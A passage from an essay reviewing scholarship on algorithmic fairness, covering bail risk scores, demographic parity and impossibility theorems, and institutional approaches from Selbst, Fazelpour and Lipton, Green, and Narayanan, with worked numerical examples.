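Designers who start from the software never consider the question in the first row. Suppose a county jail holds 500 people awaiting trial, 300 of them on nonviolent charges, and the county wants to jail fewer people. Releasing those 300 by default would leave 200 in jail. A risk score that supported release for 300 people would have the same effect only if judges followed every recommendation. In the Utah trial, judges who saw the score still set cash bail for about 72% of the people whose scores favored release.

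The county may still go ahead, since Selbst and colleagues accept that a score could be the best option, that judges have biases of their own, and that the law sometimes requires a score, as with sentencing in Pennsylvania. They would hold back when people still dispute what fairness requires or the setting is too complex to model. Read strictly, the first condition rules out nearly everything, because they also hold that fairness is contestable by nature. They deny that fair machine learning is impossible, so they must think some disputes matter more than others, but they give no way to tell which.

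For the ripple effect trap, they recommend a pilot study to see whether judges follow the score. A short pilot could miss some of the changes they warn about. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, the sociologist Stephen Barley observed that radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle with each other. Defendants may also change their behavior. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about friends' arrests, and people who guess why have a reason to lie, which would make a score that assumes honest answers less accurate. After an election, a new government could also use the score to keep people in jail, even if it was introduced to get them released.

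On formalism, Selbst and colleagues draw on the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how a new technology settles into one accepted form. At first, different groups want it to solve different problems. The argument ends when the groups with influence consider their problem solved, even if the winning design isn't the best one. A vendor of bail software may want a definition of fairness that it can sell in every state, while a defendant may want to keep a job they would lose if they spent a week in jail. If everyone agrees that "fair" means equal false positive rates, that solves the vendor's problem but perhaps not the defendant's. Selbst and colleagues worry that researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" by listening mainly to people they already know. They suggest working with advocacy groups and defendants, and giving defense lawyers a formal chance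 to dispute a score when the data are wrong or the client's situation is unusual.

Their remedy for the portability trap takes less work. They ask developers to write down the "script", a term that Akrich, whose study of French generators they cite, used for a designer's assumptions about how people will use a thing. A developer might explain, for example, that a score estimates missed court dates in one county, where judges use it to decide who gets a reminder. This is probably the weakest remedy, because nobody has to read the script. One data scientist borrowed the 80% threshold despite Fairlearn's warning about portability traps.

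The assessment also needs a boundary. The sociologist John Law coined the term "heterogeneous engineering" for planning machines and people together. A phone company, for example, has to consider regulators and roaming contracts as well as batteries. Under this approach, the county would choose the decision that has to be fair, whether to detain or release a defendant, and then model how judges make it. Whoever vouches for the system should also state what the guarantee covers. It might cover the judge's bail order but not whether defendants can pay.

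### The distance to an ideal world

A county that finishes all five steps may still find a disparity and want to close it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain why that can be a mistake. Philosophers who do "ideal theory" describe a perfectly just world and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Similarly, someone who uses a fairness metric imagines a world where, say, colleges admit two groups at the same rate, measures the gap in the real one, and adjusts the software to shrink it.

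The right response to a gap depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the gap's size. Fazelpour and Lipton take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A perfectly just society might pay no attention to race, so a college that stops considering race seems to move closer to justice. But if past discrimination still affects who applies and with what grades, the college has given up a way to repair the damage.

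Their best example comes from a 2018 paper by Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, which used real admissions data from a graduate program in computer science. The paper examined methods that equalize admission rates for men and women without considering anyone's sex directly. These methods have to favor applicants whose applications resemble women's, and in these data an applicant's intended subfield was a good predictor of sex. In a simplified version, the program at first admits 30% of applicants in machine learning and 20% in human–computer interaction (HCI). It then equalizes the overall rates for men and women by admitting 25% in each subfield.

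| | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in machine learning | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| Women in HCI | 120 | 24 | 30 |
| Men in machine learning | 160 | 48 | 40 |
| Men in HCI | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| All women | 160 | 36 (22.5%) | 40 (25%) |
| All men | 240 | 64 (26.7%) | 60 (25%) |

The program now satisfies demographic parity, but it admits fewer women in machine learning, the field where they were most underrepresented. Fazelpour and Lipton add that such a system would encourage future female applicants to choose fields where women are already common.

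The example is a stronger argument against combining equal rates with blindness to sex than against equal rates alone. A program that could consider sex might have admitted 14 women in machine learning and 26 in HCI, which also comes to 25%, though a court might object. The metric would be the same in both cases, so staff who tracked only the metric couldn't tell which had happened.

Most metrics also treat a gap the same way whichever group is behind. In American higher education, Asian students do better than white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students do worse than white students because of past discrimination. Both gaps violate demographic parity. Even where discrimination explains a gap, the current decision maker may not be the one who discriminated. If schools failed one group of pupils, an employer who hires few of them may be continuing the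 harm the schools did, and it isn't obvious how much of that harm the employer has to put right.

Fazelpour and Lipton would start from an actual complaint, look for its cause, and ask who can change it. They would then treat equalizing rates as a possible remedy, and drop it if it didn't help. This approach requires knowledge of causes, which people often dispute, and Fazelpour and Lipton admit that it also requires value judgments at every stage.

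They apply the same reasoning to the conflict theorems. A court controls only its predictions, while the base rates depend on what happened to defendants earlier. On their reading, the theorems show that we don't live in an ideal world and that no single decision maker can remove every disparity at once. The second point is right, but the theorems don't depend on injustice. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so the same conflict would arise with an imperfect test for it even in a perfectly just society.

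### Green's way out of the conflict

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, bases a reform program on a similar idea. Under what Green calls formal algorithmic fairness, evaluators look only at the moment of decision. Under substantive algorithmic fairness, they also consider the social hierarchies that shaped people's lives beforehand and how the decision affects them afterward.

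To argue for the wider view, Green considers a perfect risk score. Suppose 50% of defendants in group A and 20% in group B will commit another crime, and the score flags exactly those defendants. It satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, because perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems. A court that detains everyone flagged will jail defendants from group A at two and a half times the rate of group B. If group A's higher rate of reoffending results from generations of discrimination, then in Green's view the court is using a tool that looks fair to punish the group for having suffered that discrimination.

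Someone could object that each of those 500 people would have harmed somebody. Green replies in part that jail before trial makes people more likely to offend later, and cites a study in which this increase offset the crimes that detention had prevented.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response reduces the disparity before anyone reaches court, for example through better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, each of which Green cites as reducing crime. The structural response reduces the harm a high score causes, by detaining fewer people or by offering high-risk defendants help. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Green asks whether software could help only after considering these reforms, and some of the suggestions have little to do with risk scores,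 such as programs that speed up the clearing of old criminal records.

We can use Chouldechova's formula to work out how far this avoids the conflict. Suppose again that, in each group, a classifier catches 60% of the true cases and 60% of its flags are correct. The false positive rates must then be as follows.

| Base rate in group A | Base rate in group B | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
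|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 35% | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The relational response reduces the conflict itself. As the base rates converge, the unavoidable gap shrinks, and it disappears when they are equal. But this could take a generation, and until then judges have to work with the first row. The structural response leaves that row and the conflict unchanged, but makes the conflict much less harmful, for example by having a flag lead to a text message instead of jail.

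So the relational response could eventually solve the problem, while the structural one replaces it with a milder problem. Green more or less concedes this, writing that the strict impossibility lies in satisfying every definition "when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society". *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (Sahlgren, 2024) similarly argues that collective efforts to remove the inequalities behind local decisions can make fairness possible. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, call Sahlgren's view "cautiously optimistic". The optimism seems reasonable for a whole society but less so for a single court, because a court can't build houses or schools.

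Green's procedure also has a gap. The designer first asks whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes a hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the designer returns to formal fairness. But men commit more violent crime than women, and few people would blame this on the oppression of men. A court comparing the sexes might well answer no to both questions, return to the metrics, and find them in conflict again.

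### Bureaucracies with software in them

Narayanan calls helping to write a textbook on fairness in machine learning an "exercise in disillusionment". Looking back over about a decade, he judges that the movement for fair algorithms has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. He finds just a few cases in which discrimination was the main problem and somebody at least partly fixed it. Facebook changed how it targets ads, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police altered a tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. He credits these changes to public scrutiny and legal pressure, and calls the pressure a notable achievement. The full record is hard to judge because there is no public record when a company quietly drops a biased model before launch.

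In most other cases, Narayanan thinks discrimination was the wrong diagnosis or an incomplete one. He points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they might commit, which some philosophers and lawyers consider unjust whoever the defendants are. In the Netherlands, officials relied on software to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Narayanan blames such cases on bad data and the lack of any appeal, which equal error rates would not have fixed.

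Other cases depend on political judgments. In 2016, Amazon chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the chosen areas. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he doubts that any scholar's formula could settle how much of the country's history a retailer has to make up for, and he would leave that to public debate.

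In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Narayanan proposes to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organizations in which officials set policy and a mixture of staff and software carries it out. Margaret Mitchell also looks beyond the algorithm in the book, arguing that fairness exists only within contexts, according to Shea's 2026 review. Narayanan's contribution is to divide the organization's work into goals, policies and individual decisions, and to look for what goes wrong in each.

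Officials rarely state their goals in advance, and in 1959 Charles Lindblom argued that they can't. People learn how much they value liberty compared with safety by choosing between actual policies. But machine learning needs an explicit objective before training starts. If officials don't supply one, an engineer may pick whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan says the move to algorithms in organ transplants put doing the most good overall above other ideas about who deserves an organ, and the public hardly noticed.

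He wants policies to be based on more numbers. Researchers work hard on a model's accuracy but often leave the cutoff to intuition. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail, varying the crime and the length of the stay. If people think a month in jail is as bad as a robbery, jailing someone for a month to prevent one robbery makes sense only if the robbery is nearly certain. Stevenson and Mayson found that people feared even short stays so much that no existing risk tool could identify anyone who ought to be detained. People may care less about a stranger's month in jail than about their own, but auditing error rates would never have led anyone to ask whether detention is worth the harm.

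Cost-benefit analysis can also show whether a model is worth buying. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, expanding a program does more good than predicting more accurately who needs it. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000. A precise model costs $400,000, which leaves enough for 600 grants, and half of them go to the poorest families. A crude rule costs $100,000, which leaves enough for 900 grants, and 40% of them go to the poorest families. The city would help 360 of these families with the crude rule and 300 with the precise model.

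Narayanan is aware of the dangers of this kind of analysis. Freedom has no market price, totals can hide who bears the costs, and opponents of regulation have long favored the method because the costs of a rule are easier to count than its benefits.

Staff need discretion in individual decisions because no policy covers every case. A Facebook moderator once tried to remove a photograph of a white family with a Black child whose caption implied that the child was a pet. Her manager refused, apparently because the rules didn't cover insults that depended on an image and a caption together. Appeals can catch mistakes like this, but they require staff, and companies often buy software to spend less on staff. Narayanan would include the expense of appeals when comparing models. A slightly more accurate model may be a bad purchase if staff can't explain its decisions and every appeal takes hours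 longer.

### Where to stop

A model of a whole courthouse is still an abstraction. Selbst and colleagues require at least one technical and one social element, but a team could meet that minimum without learning much. For example, a developer might add a judge to the simulation and never talk to anyone the judge had jailed. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest*, research fields can skillfully avoid the abstraction traps and still put off dealing with the social risks that concern them.

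Green suggests starting with the disparity that people argue about most, such as race in bail hearings, and then considering how it interacts with class, sex or disability. To narrow the possible reforms, Green borrows three tests from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: whether a reform is desirable, whether it would work, and whether anyone could get it adopted. These are sensible ways to set priorities, but they don't show when an assessment has covered enough.

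Some recent work keeps the statistical methods but studies more of the surrounding system. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) studies people as members of networks and rankings instead of as separate rows of data. A navigation app that improves traffic overall could ruin the shops in one neighborhood by sending everyone around it, and comparing error rates for individual drivers wouldn't reveal this.

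Ferrara also describes a test of how a model reaches its decisions. A model might produce equal selection rates by favoring a group on one feature and penalizing it on another. To detect this, the auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second program to predict people's groups only from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently. Comparisons of outcomes miss this difference, so the test shows that a formal method can cover part of procedure. But it tests only the software, and would give the same result whether or not a benefit office held hearings. The triage score that Imai and colleagues proposed for courts in 2026 comes closer to evaluating the institution, because it counts the effects of bail itself on people.

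### Enforcement and speed

Regulators would find a broad assessment harder to enforce than a metric. New York's officials struggled to enforce even a law that requires little more than a published ratio. If the law instead required employers to study their whole hiring process, two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, which could then publish the one it preferred. Green accepts that the questions in such an assessment have no neutral answers and wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in answering them, which may be fair but doesn't give an inspector anything to check.

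Inspectors could check some parts of an institution, such as whether rejected applicants can appeal, how long appeals take and how many succeed. They could also ask for the organization's goals in writing, since Narayanan wants those to be legible to the public. He is less sure about comprehensive accountability laws such as the EU's AI Act, and says it remains to be seen whether companies will respond with "compliance theater".

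A narrow claim is also easier to refute. Fazelpour and Lipton criticize the hiring platform pymetrics for relying on demographic parity alone when it advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Because the company had named its test, critics could explain what the test left out. This would have been harder if the company had said only that it had considered the social context.

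Narrow tests are also fast. ProPublica's reporters exposed the disparity in COMPAS with public records from one county. The Dane County trial, which studied judges as well as the score, began in 2017, and its final results came out in 2024. Narayanan grants that ProPublica's figures persuaded the public while academics were still arguing whether unequal error rates mattered. Green cites the same audit as an example of how evaluating algorithms can support deeper reform.

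Critics of metrics often fear that small fixes make deeper reform less likely. Green argues that adopting a risk score makes it seem legitimate to jail people for what they might do. Narayanan is more cautious and says the effect is hard to test. He judges the metrics by whether they have prevented harm, and it isn't clear that studying the whole institution would do better by that standard. Movements to reform particular institutions, such as those in criminal justice, already exist, and he considers their record mixed.
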